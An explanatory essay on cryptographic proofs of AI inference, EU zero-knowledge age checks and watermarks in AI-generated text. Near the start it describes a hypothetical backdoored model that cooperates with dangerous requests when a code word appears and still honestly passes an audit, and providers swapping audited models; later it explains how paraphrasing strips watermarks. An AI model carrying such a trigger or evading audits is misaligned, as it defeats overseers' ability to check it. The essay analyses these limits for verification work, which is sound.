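Checking a proof takes much less time than making one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4. The paper also proposes a faster method, in which the provider commits to all its intermediate results but opens only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds. However, the method reveals the weights along the path, and its proof is almost twenty times larger.

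Proving a full training run is still infeasible for large models. At VeriLoRA's slowest reported speed, 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take one processor almost 29 days, and this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long with its proof as without it.

### A correct proof about an unsafe model

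Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by testing the finished model. The auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The company then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. After the test, the company proves the score. At 131 seconds per question, the operations the prototype covers would take just over seven hours for 200 questions.

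This order of events works like the inspector's choice of detectors, and it solves a problem with tests that companies can see in advance. But the proof guarantees only the score. Suppose the auditor asks 200 dangerous questions and the model refuses 198. If somebody has trained the model to cooperate whenever a request contains a certain code word, and none of the 200 questions contains it, the company can still honestly prove a score of 99 percent. An auditor with full access might miss the code word too, but could at least examine the weights or follow up on odd behaviour. The secrecy that makes the proof acceptable to the company prevents this kind of investigation.

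Similarly, a proof of correct output doesn't guarantee the model's quality. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider could keep a model's official size and structure but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof would still be valid because the committed model did produce the output, but a customer who wanted the quality of a large model would not get it.

The company might also use one model for the audit and another for the public. Users could detect this if every answer came with a proof tied to the audited commitment, but that would bring back the extra computation needed to prove every answer. Even then, the proof usually covers a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers, and that copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

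Software mistakes can also undermine the guarantee. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for their speed tests, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and still pass the check. They describe this as a limitation of that code.

zkLLM and VeriLoRA also carry a mathematical risk, because both use commitments based on elliptic-curve cryptography, which came under suspicion in December 2026. If the suspected weakness extends to the curves they use, a cheater might be able to forge proofs. Hash-based commitments avoid elliptic curves, but Xia and colleagues found no such system with public code that could handle a large language model from start to finish.

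### Declared and undeclared computing

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem that hidden warheads pose for arms control. A country might declare 100,000 AI chips and prove that every calculation on them followed the rules, while training a forbidden model on 20,000 undeclared ones. All the proofs would be correct, but no calculation on the declared chips can show that the country has no others.

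*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats cryptography as one part of a larger system and describes four groups of techniques.

- Each country can watch the others through satellite images, intelligence work and estimates of their chips and power supply.
- Features built into AI chips can vouch for the software that runs on them.
- Separate devices, for example in a data centre's network, can record what passes between the chips.
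- People can help as inspectors, interviewees or whistleblowers.

Only the first and last of these have much chance of finding an undeclared site. A register of chips, perhaps with location checks, would make it harder to build one unnoticed. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres, so inspectors could not rely on finding one enormous building.

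Their main designs for declared sites use commitments but don't require a proof of every calculation. Chips or network devices produce commitments to the data and software in use. The country later supplies the real data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, check whether it follows the rules and release only the result.

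The neutral centre can check a random sample of records. If a country commits to 10,000 records of its training and falsifies 100 of them, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. The tests run at normal speed because nobody has to turn them into equations. But the parties have to trust the chips, devices and guards at the centre, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would rest on mathematics and correct software.

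Harack and colleagues think countries couldn't verify rules for data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where secrecy is greatest and the devices move around.

### The case for zero-knowledge proofs

Supporters are right that secrecy blocks audits. A company has good reasons not to hand its weights to a foreign government, and a hospital can't publish the patient records it used to train a model. A regulator with legal powers can often inspect a model in confidence, which may be simpler and more thorough than a proof. But rival states have no such power over each other, and a customer who suspects that a provider has switched models has no such power over the provider. For them, a proof that guarantees something narrow may be much better than no guarantee.

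Proofs are also getting faster to produce. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, zkGPT took about 0.68 seconds per token, and the reported times for the newer DeepProve and zkAgent are 0.30 to 0.47 seconds, though on different computers. Providers can commit to a model's weights once and reuse the commitment for every later proof. TensorZKP, a recent system, runs on the parts of a graphics processor designed for AI, with a reported 36-fold gain over ordinary software for the same kind of processor.

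Such gains don't always carry over to the whole proof. Another system, Chimera, made sumcheck almost eight times faster, but complete proofs became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because other steps took up most of the remaining time. Xia and colleagues tried four changes meant to improve zkLLM. Some helped and others made it slower, and the total went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Only three of the twenty hardware designs they reviewed had been tested with a neural network, and none of those networks was a language model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models, six months before noze examined Attestable's much faster figures.

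## Zero-knowledge proofs for online age checks

In an online age check, a zero-knowledge proof is meant to show that a person is old enough without revealing their identity. More governments now require such checks. UK rules on "highly effective" age checks took effect on 25 July 2025, and Australia has banned children under 16 from social media. About half of US states have some kind of age verification law, according to *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The European Commission wants to keep children under 13 off social media and enforce this with an app it built, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

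The simplest check is to make every user upload an identity document. A site that needs one fact then also gets a full name, a document number and perhaps an address. *Private Evidence*, by Bootsma, Ellen and colleagues, points out that the site could use this data for targeted advertising. Users can't confirm that a company has deleted their documents, and EFF notes that companies that promised to delete data, including age verification companies, have already had it stolen or leaked. Adults face these risks too, because a site can't identify minors without checking everyone.

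### How a phone proves "over 18"

The European Commission's app is meant to avoid this. The Commission's *Threat Model* sets out how the app works and what could go wrong. Suppose Maria, who is 34, wants to visit a gambling site.

1. Maria proves her age once to an issuer, for example with a national electronic ID. The issuer signs a batch of about thirty credentials, which contain the statement "over 18" but no name or date of birth. They expire within three months.
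2. The gambling site sends Maria's phone a random number that it has never used before.
3. The app shows Maria which site is asking, and she approves with a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The phone proves that it holds a credential with a valid signature from an issuer. The proof includes the site's random number, so nobody can record it and use it again elsewhere.
5. The site checks the proof against a public list of approved issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer.

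The fourth step has two versions. In the plain version, the phone hands over one of the signed credentials. Each signature is a unique string of characters, so two sites that received the same one would know they had the same visitor. The app therefore deletes each credential after one use, which is why it needs thirty. In the zero-knowledge version, the phone proves that it has a signed credential without handing it over, so the sites receive no signature to compare.

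Both versions rely on the issuer's signature, which uses the 256-bit elliptic curve P-256. The Commission rates the remaining risk of forgery as "None", because a forger would have to steal a key or break well-studied cryptography. That rating may no longer hold if Valsorda's suspicion about common 256-bit curves is right and extends to P-256. A forger could then sign false credentials, and the zero-knowledge version would accept them too.

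The input problem also arises at enrolment. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* describes a demonstration in which the phone scans a passport, compares the photo with a video selfie and sends nothing to an outside server. This protects privacy, but the phone's owner could manipulate the app, and the issuer would have no independent evidence that the phone had run the checks. The European Commission tells countries to replace this method before launch, either with electronic ID or with checks that involve a server. More reliable enrolment may therefore give the issuer more personal data.

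### Who can still trace a visit

The privacy guarantee depends on who is trying to trace Maria and which version her phone uses.

| Who tries to trace Maria | Plain credential | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites that compare the proofs they received | Can't, if the app uses each credential only once | Can't |
| The issuer alone | Can't, because the site never contacts it | Can't, for the same reason |
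| The issuer and a site together | Can, if both kept copies of the credential | Can't, because the site has no copy |
| A site that recognises Maria's browser or account | Can | Can |

In the Commission's design, an issuer needs a site's help to trace a credential, and even then can trace only plain credentials. EFF's warning that an issuer could track every use of a credential doesn't match this design, but it could apply to others, or to this one if a country changes it. *What's wrong with EU age verification* (vrypan, 2026) lists several ways to undermine the guarantee, including checks for cancelled credentials that reveal where people use them, and national apps with closed code that nobody has audited. The EU specification lets countries add a list of cancelled credentials, and whether checking it reveals where people use their credentials depends on how the list is designed.

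A plain credential also reveals which issuer signed it, and so usually the user's country. In both versions, the issuer learns who Maria is when she enrols. Zero-knowledge proofs protect her later visits to sites, but she still has to trust the issuer to delete her documents.

### The EU app and Google Wallet in late 2026

The European Commission's *Blueprint age verification solution help protect minors online* describes zero-knowledge technology as "included in the solution". The Commission started a pilot in July 2025 and released a second version of its design that October. When the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, declared the age verification app technically ready in April 2026, the proofs could be switched on in the Android version but were unfinished on iPhones, according to Biometric Update. EFF wrote in August that they still worked only in a demonstration build that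 most people couldn't use.

That same month, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the European Commission made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method in its specification, with plain credentials as a fallback. Sites must accept both, so people with older phones can still use the app, with weaker privacy. The fallback also lets a country switch off the zero-knowledge method if someone finds a flaw in it.

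The European Commission asked all member states to introduce the app by the end of 2026, either on its own or inside a digital identity wallet (Ververis, 2026, *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade*). In November, the Commission still listed France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as running pilots, but it did not say which of them had switched on zero-knowledge proofs. A requirement in the specification is therefore weak evidence that people in those countries are using the proofs.

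The mathematics comes from Google, which released its proof software in July 2025 for anyone to use. Google's *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance* offered the software to EU countries for their identity wallets. The EU specification requires Longfellow, a scheme from this software. The nonprofit ISRG, a panel of academics and Trail of Bits, the firm that audited Voatz, reviewed Longfellow in 2025. The European Commission reports that later releases fixed the problems they found.

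It is less clear how far Google has got with its own wallet. In *Bringing secure digital identity and payment tools to more people*, Linarducci (June 2026) wrote that Google was "now giving" customers of Sparkasse, a German savings bank group, a way to prove their age. But Thurrott's *Google Wallet App Will Soon Add Support for Digital IDs* reported that this would arrive "in the coming months", and Android Authority's *Google Wallet is working on two new tricks* (2026) reported that Google was still testing an age tool in the wallet by mid-July. Linarducci promised that users would not reveal their name, address or date of birth but did not mention zero-knowledge proofs, and a plain credential can also keep those details private.

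Some smaller systems already use the technique. Bootsma and colleagues give the example of Yivi, a Dutch identity wallet that lets people share single facts about themselves, such as their age.

### Flaws around the proof

The day after von der Leyen's announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore posted about weaknesses in the app. He found that it stored sensitive data, including photos and biometrics, unencrypted on the phone, according to TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*. The Commission said that researchers had tested a "demo version" and that it had fixed the flaw. SOFX's *EU declared age app ready while GitHub flagged it unfit* reports that Moore and the cryptographer Olivier Blazy replied that they had used the latest published code. The code carried a notice that it was an early release, not recommended for real use. The notice supports the Commission's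 defence of the code but makes it harder to justify calling the app ready.

Moore later bypassed the July version with a browser extension, according to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*. EFF says the bypass got the system to accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly, without a fresh check. The specification is supposed to prevent this, since each plain credential works once and each proof is tied to one visit.

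Both findings concerned storage and session checks, not the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs. That doesn't help a user whose photo leaks from the phone, but it means programmers can fix the flaws without replacing the proof system. Corby, who heads an association of age-check companies, makes this point in a reply to EFF: "A badly baked cake does not mean its ingredients are defective." Corby recommends regular outside audits against international standards. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout age verification app* (2026) also asks countries for independent security checks. These would be valuable because the Commission's risk ratings assume that each country completes fifteen tasks that the published app leaves to it.

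### A minor with an adult's credential

Zero-knowledge proofs address much of the risk that a site or an issuer collects people's identities during an age check. Age checks exist to address a separate risk, that minors reach content meant for adults. The proof shows that a phone holds an adult's credential, but not that an adult is using the phone.

Suppose Leo is 15 and has a 19-year-old sister. She could approve a check for him, lend him her phone and PIN, or enrol under her own name on his phone. In each case the signature is genuine and the proof is correct. Leo could also visit a site that doesn't check ages, or use a VPN to appear to be in another country.

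| How Leo gets through | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| His sister approves the check | The default method requires her phone to be near his browser | She can sit next to him |
| He uses her phone | The app asks for its own PIN or biometrics | He may know the PIN |
| She enrols on his phone | The credentials expire within three months | He can pass checks alone until then |
| He finds a site that doesn't check, or uses a VPN | Nothing in the app | The site never asks him for a proof |

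The European Commission acknowledges the first three. It rates the remaining risk of each as "Medium", the highest rating it gives to any threat, and says a willing adult can always pass a check for a minor. It aims instead to stop people from doing this remotely or on a large scale. For example, limiting how many batches one person can get makes it harder to sell adult credentials to thousands of teenagers. This is a reasonable goal, but it covers few cases like Leo's, where the helper is a sister rather than a business.

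The app could better prevent credential sharing by scanning the user's face at every check to confirm that they are the person who enrolled, but the Commission rejected this as disproportionately intrusive for a yes-or-no question. Unlinkable proofs may also make sharing harder to detect. If fifty accounts on a site all rely on credentials from one phone, the site cannot tell from the proofs. The Commission counts the limit of about thirty single-use credentials as a safeguard against sharing, but it describes only the credentials used without zero-knowledge proofs as single-use. On a phone that uses zero-knowledge proofs, the three-month expiry may be the main limit on sharing.

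### Early evidence from the UK and Australia

The best-documented change in the UK is a rise in VPN use. Daily users increased from about 650,000 before the rules took effect on 25 July 2025 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, according to a March 2026 government report quoted by Reason (2026).

That is an increase of at least 750,000 people a day, but the figure doesn't separate children from adults, and many of the new users may have been adults who didn't want to upload a passport. The peak also came about three weeks after the rules began, when interest was probably greatest, so it may overstate the lasting change. The figure shows that many people reacted to the rules. But it counts people who may have gone around the checks and leaves out children who stopped visiting a site because of them, so it can't show whether fewer children saw pornography.

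Barnett cites press coverage of two mid-2026 studies of Australia's ban for under-16s. One, covered by the Guardian in June, found no substantial effects. The other, covered by Reuters in July, found that the ban was failing at its first step, the age checks. Barnett uses the studies to argue that most age verification laws tend to fail at their main goal, but gives no figures and doesn't describe how either study was done.

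These results are a warning sign for supporters of the ban, but two early studies of one country can't support a claim about most laws. "No substantial effects" could mean that children kept their accounts, that they moved to other platforms, or that the study was too small to detect a moderate change. It also matters whether the researchers measured accounts, hours online or children's wellbeing, because a ban could reduce the number of accounts without improving wellbeing. Neither country's experience tests the EU app. Fewer adults might use VPNs if the check were more private, but Leo's sister could help him just as easily.

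### A compromise or a checkpoint

Supporters of the app can point out that governments already require age checks, and that a signed "over 18" statement is far less intrusive than a passport scan. vrypan argues on similar grounds that critics should stop fighting a system built to protect privacy and instead push for controls to ensure countries build it properly.

More than 400 researchers took the opposite view in an open letter in March 2026, calling for a halt to the introduction of age checks. They said people could easily evade the checks, which could also create a worldwide infrastructure for surveillance and censorship, according to MLex's *Researchers urge moratorium on online age checks; warn of censorship, surveillance risks* (2026). AVPA (2026), Corby's association, whose members sell age checks, replied that the letter judged all age checks by the worst, most centralised designs.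 That is a fair answer to the worry about databases of passports, but a weaker one to the worry about control. Once most sites require a credential, whoever approves the issuers and apps has power over who can use the internet, even if nobody can trace a single visit. A government could later use the equipment it had installed for gambling sites to demand the same proof for political forums, for example.

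Age checks can also exclude people, and better cryptography doesn't fix this. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials from central authorities can shut people out. An adult with no passport, electronic ID or suitable phone can't prove their age. The EU design allows other routes, such as a bank's app or a visit to a service counter, which would help some of these people, but phone requirements could reduce that benefit. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a contributor to the project's public discussion urged it to drop a plan to rely on Google's and Apple's device checks. The Commission now presents those checks as one option for national apps.

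Not all groups that campaign for children treat privacy as an obstacle. In March 2026, the US group Fairplay joined two privacy organisations in a letter about the Federal Trade Commission's policy on age verification. EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026) reports that they welcomed the regulator's effort but said its policy "sets a weak federal floor" for how companies handle the data.

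There is also a good argument for accepting age checks that only partly work. A check that a determined 16-year-old can get around might still stop a 9-year-old from opening a pornographic site by accident, and a parent may care more about the 9-year-old. But somebody would still have to find out how many children the check stops, and whether that justifies the burden on everyone else.

### Private and effective are different results

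King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026) recounts that von der Leyen said in April that platforms had "no more excuses" for failing to check ages. This is a good reply to a platform that says it can't check ages without collecting passports, because the app, if it works as designed, makes that possible. But her statement offers no evidence on whether checking ages keeps children away from the content.

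Privacy has been one of the main objections to age checks, so supporters who answer it with zero-knowledge proofs may feel that they have won the argument for the policy. They have removed a reason to reject it, but the reasons to adopt it are as strong or weak as before. Soares (2026), in *The EU's Age Verification Fix May Create More Problems Than it Solves*, reports that researchers and civil society groups say the wider push for age checks may be solving the wrong problem, a concern that a better proof system wouldn't address.

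Suppose a gambling site holds 50,000 passport scans, and 300 of the 1,000 15-year-olds in a town use it each month. The site then deletes the scans and switches to zero-knowledge proofs. This benefits the 50,000 people whose passports were stored, but the number of scans doesn't measure how many 15-year-olds use the site. That number could stay at 300, fall if more sites check ages because the new method is private, or rise if sharing credentials becomes harder to detect.

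Critics can make the same mistake. Moore's findings are good reasons to delay the app, but they don't show that age checks fail to protect children, which is a separate question from whether the app has flaws.

Counting the countries that adopt the app, or the proofs that sites accept, can't show whether the checks protect children either, because Leo's proof looks the same as his sister's. Researchers could ask children in the seven pilot countries, before and after launch, what they have seen online and how they got to it, and ask the same questions in EU countries that start later. If exposure fell more in the pilot countries, that would be evidence that the checks protect children.

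## Watermarks in AI-generated text

A watermark in AI-generated text is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a detector with the right secret key can measure it. Google was watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot by 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would also watermark their text, to comply with a European Union law.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, mention election manipulation, fake news, cheating on coursework, and AI text that lowers the quality of later training data as problems watermarks could help address. A watermark that works against a student in a hurry may do little against a government propaganda office, because the two will respond to it very differently.

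### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word might be "grey" or "overcast", and either would fit. The software can therefore use a secret rule instead of an ordinary random number to choose between them. Someone who knows the rule can later check whether a text follows it more often than chance would explain.

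The green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the easiest to follow.

1. The software hashes the previous token, together with a secret key if the detector is to stay private.
2. The hash determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes with the previous token, so no word is always green.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount and then draws the next token as usual.

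The watermark affects word choice much more when several words are plausible than when one is nearly certain. In one test, it multiplied a green token's odds by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the software picks the green one 88 percent of the time. But if "Obama" has a 99.9 percent chance of following "Barack" and is red, it still appears at least 99.3 percent of the time.

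The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In a text of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5, an ordinary writer would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed by chance.

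In their test on 200-token passages that continued news articles, the watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. The passages it missed were mostly ones in which the model had reproduced a memorised text nearly word for word.

The calculation treats every token as a separate trial, but repeated phrases aren't separate trials. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a journalist who repeats the full name twenty times produces twenty green tokens, which could make the detector wrongly flag the article as watermarked. The detector can prevent this by counting each pair of words only once.

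### Aaronson's scheme and the tournament method

The green list changes the model's probabilities at every step. In autumn 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was on leave at OpenAI, worked out a scheme that leaves the probabilities the same on average. A function turns the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token into a number *r* between 0 and 1 that looks random. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where *p* is the probability the model gives that candidate.

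Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and gets an *r* of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.7. The values are 0.31 for "grey" and 0.41 for "overcast", so the software writes "overcast". The *r* values would differ with other preceding words, and over many contexts the software would choose "grey" 60 percent of the time. However, the chosen words tend to have an *r* close to 1, and anyone with the key can check this without knowing the prompt or the probabilities.

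OpenAI tested the scheme but didn't deploy it, mainly because it feared losing customers, according to Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. The key and the preceding words give each word a score of 0 or 1 for every round. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives an example with four words and three rounds.

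| Word | Probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eight entrants make four pairs. "Cloudy" ties with "grey" and goes through by chance, and another "grey" beats "overcast". A second "overcast" ties with "gloomy" and goes through, and the last pair is two copies of "grey", so "grey" advances. In the second round, "grey" ties with "cloudy" and goes through, and "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, and the software writes "grey".

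A detector recalculates the scores of every token in a text and averages them. An unmarked text should average about 0.5 and a marked one slightly more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used the four preceding tokens and 30 rounds, so a 200-token text yields 6,000 scores. The tournament slowed their test model by only 0.57 percent.

All three methods need enough words and enough free choices among them. With the green list, 130 green tokens out of 200 give a z-score of 4.2, but the same share in a shorter text, 26 out of 40, gives only 1.9. Factual text can offer too few free choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so it fills every place in the tournament and wins whatever its scores are. More advanced models also tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves less room for a watermark. Anthropic expects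 code to carry less of the watermark than prose, while Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of free choices, such as the names of variables.

### What a mark in Claude's text shows

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text. The company's key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, confirm that a person wrote something, or identify text from another company's model, which would have a different key. The watermark contains no information about the user.

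Because the mark exists only in words that Claude chose, its strength depends on the kind of help a writer asked for.

| How the text came about | What a check with Claude's key would probably find |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long essay | A clear mark |
| A person wrote the essay and Claude corrected the commas | Too little to detect |
| A person wrote the essay in Polish and Claude translated it into English | A clear mark, since Claude chose every English word |
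| Claude wrote the essay and another model reworded it completely | Nothing |
| Gemini wrote the essay | Nothing |

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that when press offices use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts, the resulting text could carry an AI mark. The detector would be working correctly, but a reader who took the mark to mean that a machine made up the content would be wrong.

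Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models. For six of them, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings that control the output's randomness.

### Who can run the detector

In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". By early September it had opened one, which it calls a private preview, to regulators, news organisations and researchers, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). Educational organisations, law enforcement, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output can also apply. The public tool at Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads signed notes attached to files but doesn't check text. Most people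 still had no way to test a text in late November, as Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

Companies have a security reason to limit access to watermark detectors, since anyone with unlimited use of one could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI worried about this. But limiting access also prevents most outsiders from measuring how often the detector is wrong.

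Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for the watermark without the key by having Claude write a 40-digit number at the end of a short phrase and then choose one of four fruits. Only the last digit of the number varied. If a key and the preceding tokens steer the choice, a given digit should favour the same fruit regardless of the rest of the phrase.

On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, the average share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the digit. On two Claude models not watermarked at the time, it varied by 7 and 12 points. However, Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals also depended on the digit, so the result was inconclusive under rules set beforehand.

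In November, after Anthropic had added the watermark to Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models, Desyatirikov repeated the test on it. The variation rose from 12 to 47 points on the same prompts, with a pattern much like Fable's and no refusals. The other comparison model, Haiku 4.5, also had the watermark by then but showed no clear change. An open model without a watermark had produced a variation of 59 points, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's results. The change in Sonnet 5 is good evidence for this, but the test can't measure how often Anthropic's detector would wrongly flag a student's essay.

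### The dispute over quality

Two days after Anthropic's explanation, the technology writer John Gruber objected in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For example, "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are similar but not identical. Gruber wants a model to choose the most precise word every time, regardless of whether anyone wants to trace the text later.

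Aaronson replied that the software was already choosing words at random. With the watermark off, Claude might still write "jumped" one time and "leaped" another, so removing the mark wouldn't give Gruber the best word each time. Gruber also described the method in terms of green and red lists, which make some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities, whereas a tournament with two entrants per match leaves those probabilities unchanged on average. A reader of Aaronson's blog quotes a follow-up in which Gruber accepts that a mark might leave the quality unchanged but considers it highly unlikely.

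The best evidence on how watermarks affect text quality comes from Google. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, well within chance. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

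These results make a noticeable loss of quality in everyday use unlikely. They are weaker evidence about carefully written prose, because somebody who gives a recipe a thumbs-up isn't judging its word choice. Dathathri and colleagues also found that repeated answers to the same prompt become somewhat less varied, which might matter to a novelist who asks for ten versions of a sentence.

SynthID-Text has a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces quality somewhat. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests but hasn't disclosed its settings, so outsiders can't confirm which version Claude uses. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that users who can't check such assurances will reasonably assume the worst. The most prominent complaint it found was that the watermark would inevitably damage code, although the method has little effect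 where only one token would be correct.

### What happens when someone rewrites the text

The lack of a public detector also makes it hard to judge products that promise to remove Claude's watermark. A seller can show that the words have changed, but usually neither the seller nor the buyer can check whether the watermark is gone. A tool that only deletes invisible characters would not remove the watermark, because Claude's doesn't use any.

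Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that simple edits would have a limited effect on a strict version of their method, which never uses red tokens. If an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a text of 1,000, at least 600 would still be green, and the z-score would be 6.3. SynthID-Text is more sensitive to scattered edits when it uses four preceding tokens, because a token keeps its original scores only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If somebody changes one token in five at random, about a third of the tokens still carry the signal (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A paraphrase usually changes more than one in five.

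Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, ran a small test of whether a text watermark survives rewriting. They generated answers to five prompts with Google's open model Gemma 2, using a SynthID-Text watermark from the open-source toolkit MarkLLM. A different model then wrote a paraphrase and a summary of each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions.

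The test is too small to give a reliable rate, and it used an open reimplementation rather than Google's or Anthropic's own system. The scores were also very close together. The toolkit flagged anything above 0.52, and the four detected originals scored between 0.5201 and 0.5267. One paraphrase scored 0.5176, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. Two of the ten rewritten texts came from the original that the detector missed, and one of them scored higher than that original, which suggests chance played a large part.

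*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a larger test, also with MarkLLM, in which a paraphrase removed the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had first found it. Paraphrasing also removed every detected mark from two other methods, one of them the green list. But the SynthID setup detected only 20 percent of marked texts before editing, and it wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of unmarked ones. Results from a detector this weak probably exaggerate how fragile a well-tuned watermark is. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which detection fell to about 50 percent after a paraphrase and 23 percent after translation.

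Some other designs survive paraphrasing better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to watermark its text by following written instructions. After three rounds of paraphrasing, a randomly chosen marked text still scored higher than an unmarked one about 80 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the type of mark. That is well above the 50 percent expected by chance, but too low to support an accusation against one person.

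### Why a determined editor can win

A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that better engineering will solve this completely. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) calls a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without making the text noticeably worse, and proves that no watermark is strong if two assumptions hold.

- **Judging quality:** the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt.
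- **Moving between good answers:** the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

If a prompt has a million good answers, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent can treat only about 10,000 of them as marked. Otherwise it would flag too many people who wrote their own answers. An attacker who makes enough random changes to a marked answer, and undoes any that lower the quality, ends up with a nearly random good answer, which has about a 99 percent chance of looking unmarked. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works.

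The first assumption is plausible for a short opinion piece but less so for a chemistry essay, where a student may not notice that a new word has introduced an error. The second fails if a text has only one good wording, but such a text couldn't carry a watermark either. The proof doesn't show that removing a watermark requires few resources, or that most people will try. Aaronson accepts that probably no method can be foolproof, but hopes that marks based on a text's underlying concepts will be much harder to remove.

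*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) likewise treats strong watermarking as impossible against someone who adapts to the detector. It proposes certifying detectors before release and recalibrating them afterwards. This would help estimate errors on ordinary text, but it wouldn't stop a determined editor from evading detection.

### How often a flag is right

Even when nobody tries to remove the mark, a detector's flags are less reliable if few texts carry it. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 essays carry the mark, the detector flags 90 of them and 9 unmarked essays, so 91 percent of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 carry the mark, it flags 9 of them and about 10 unmarked essays, so 48 percent of its flags are right.

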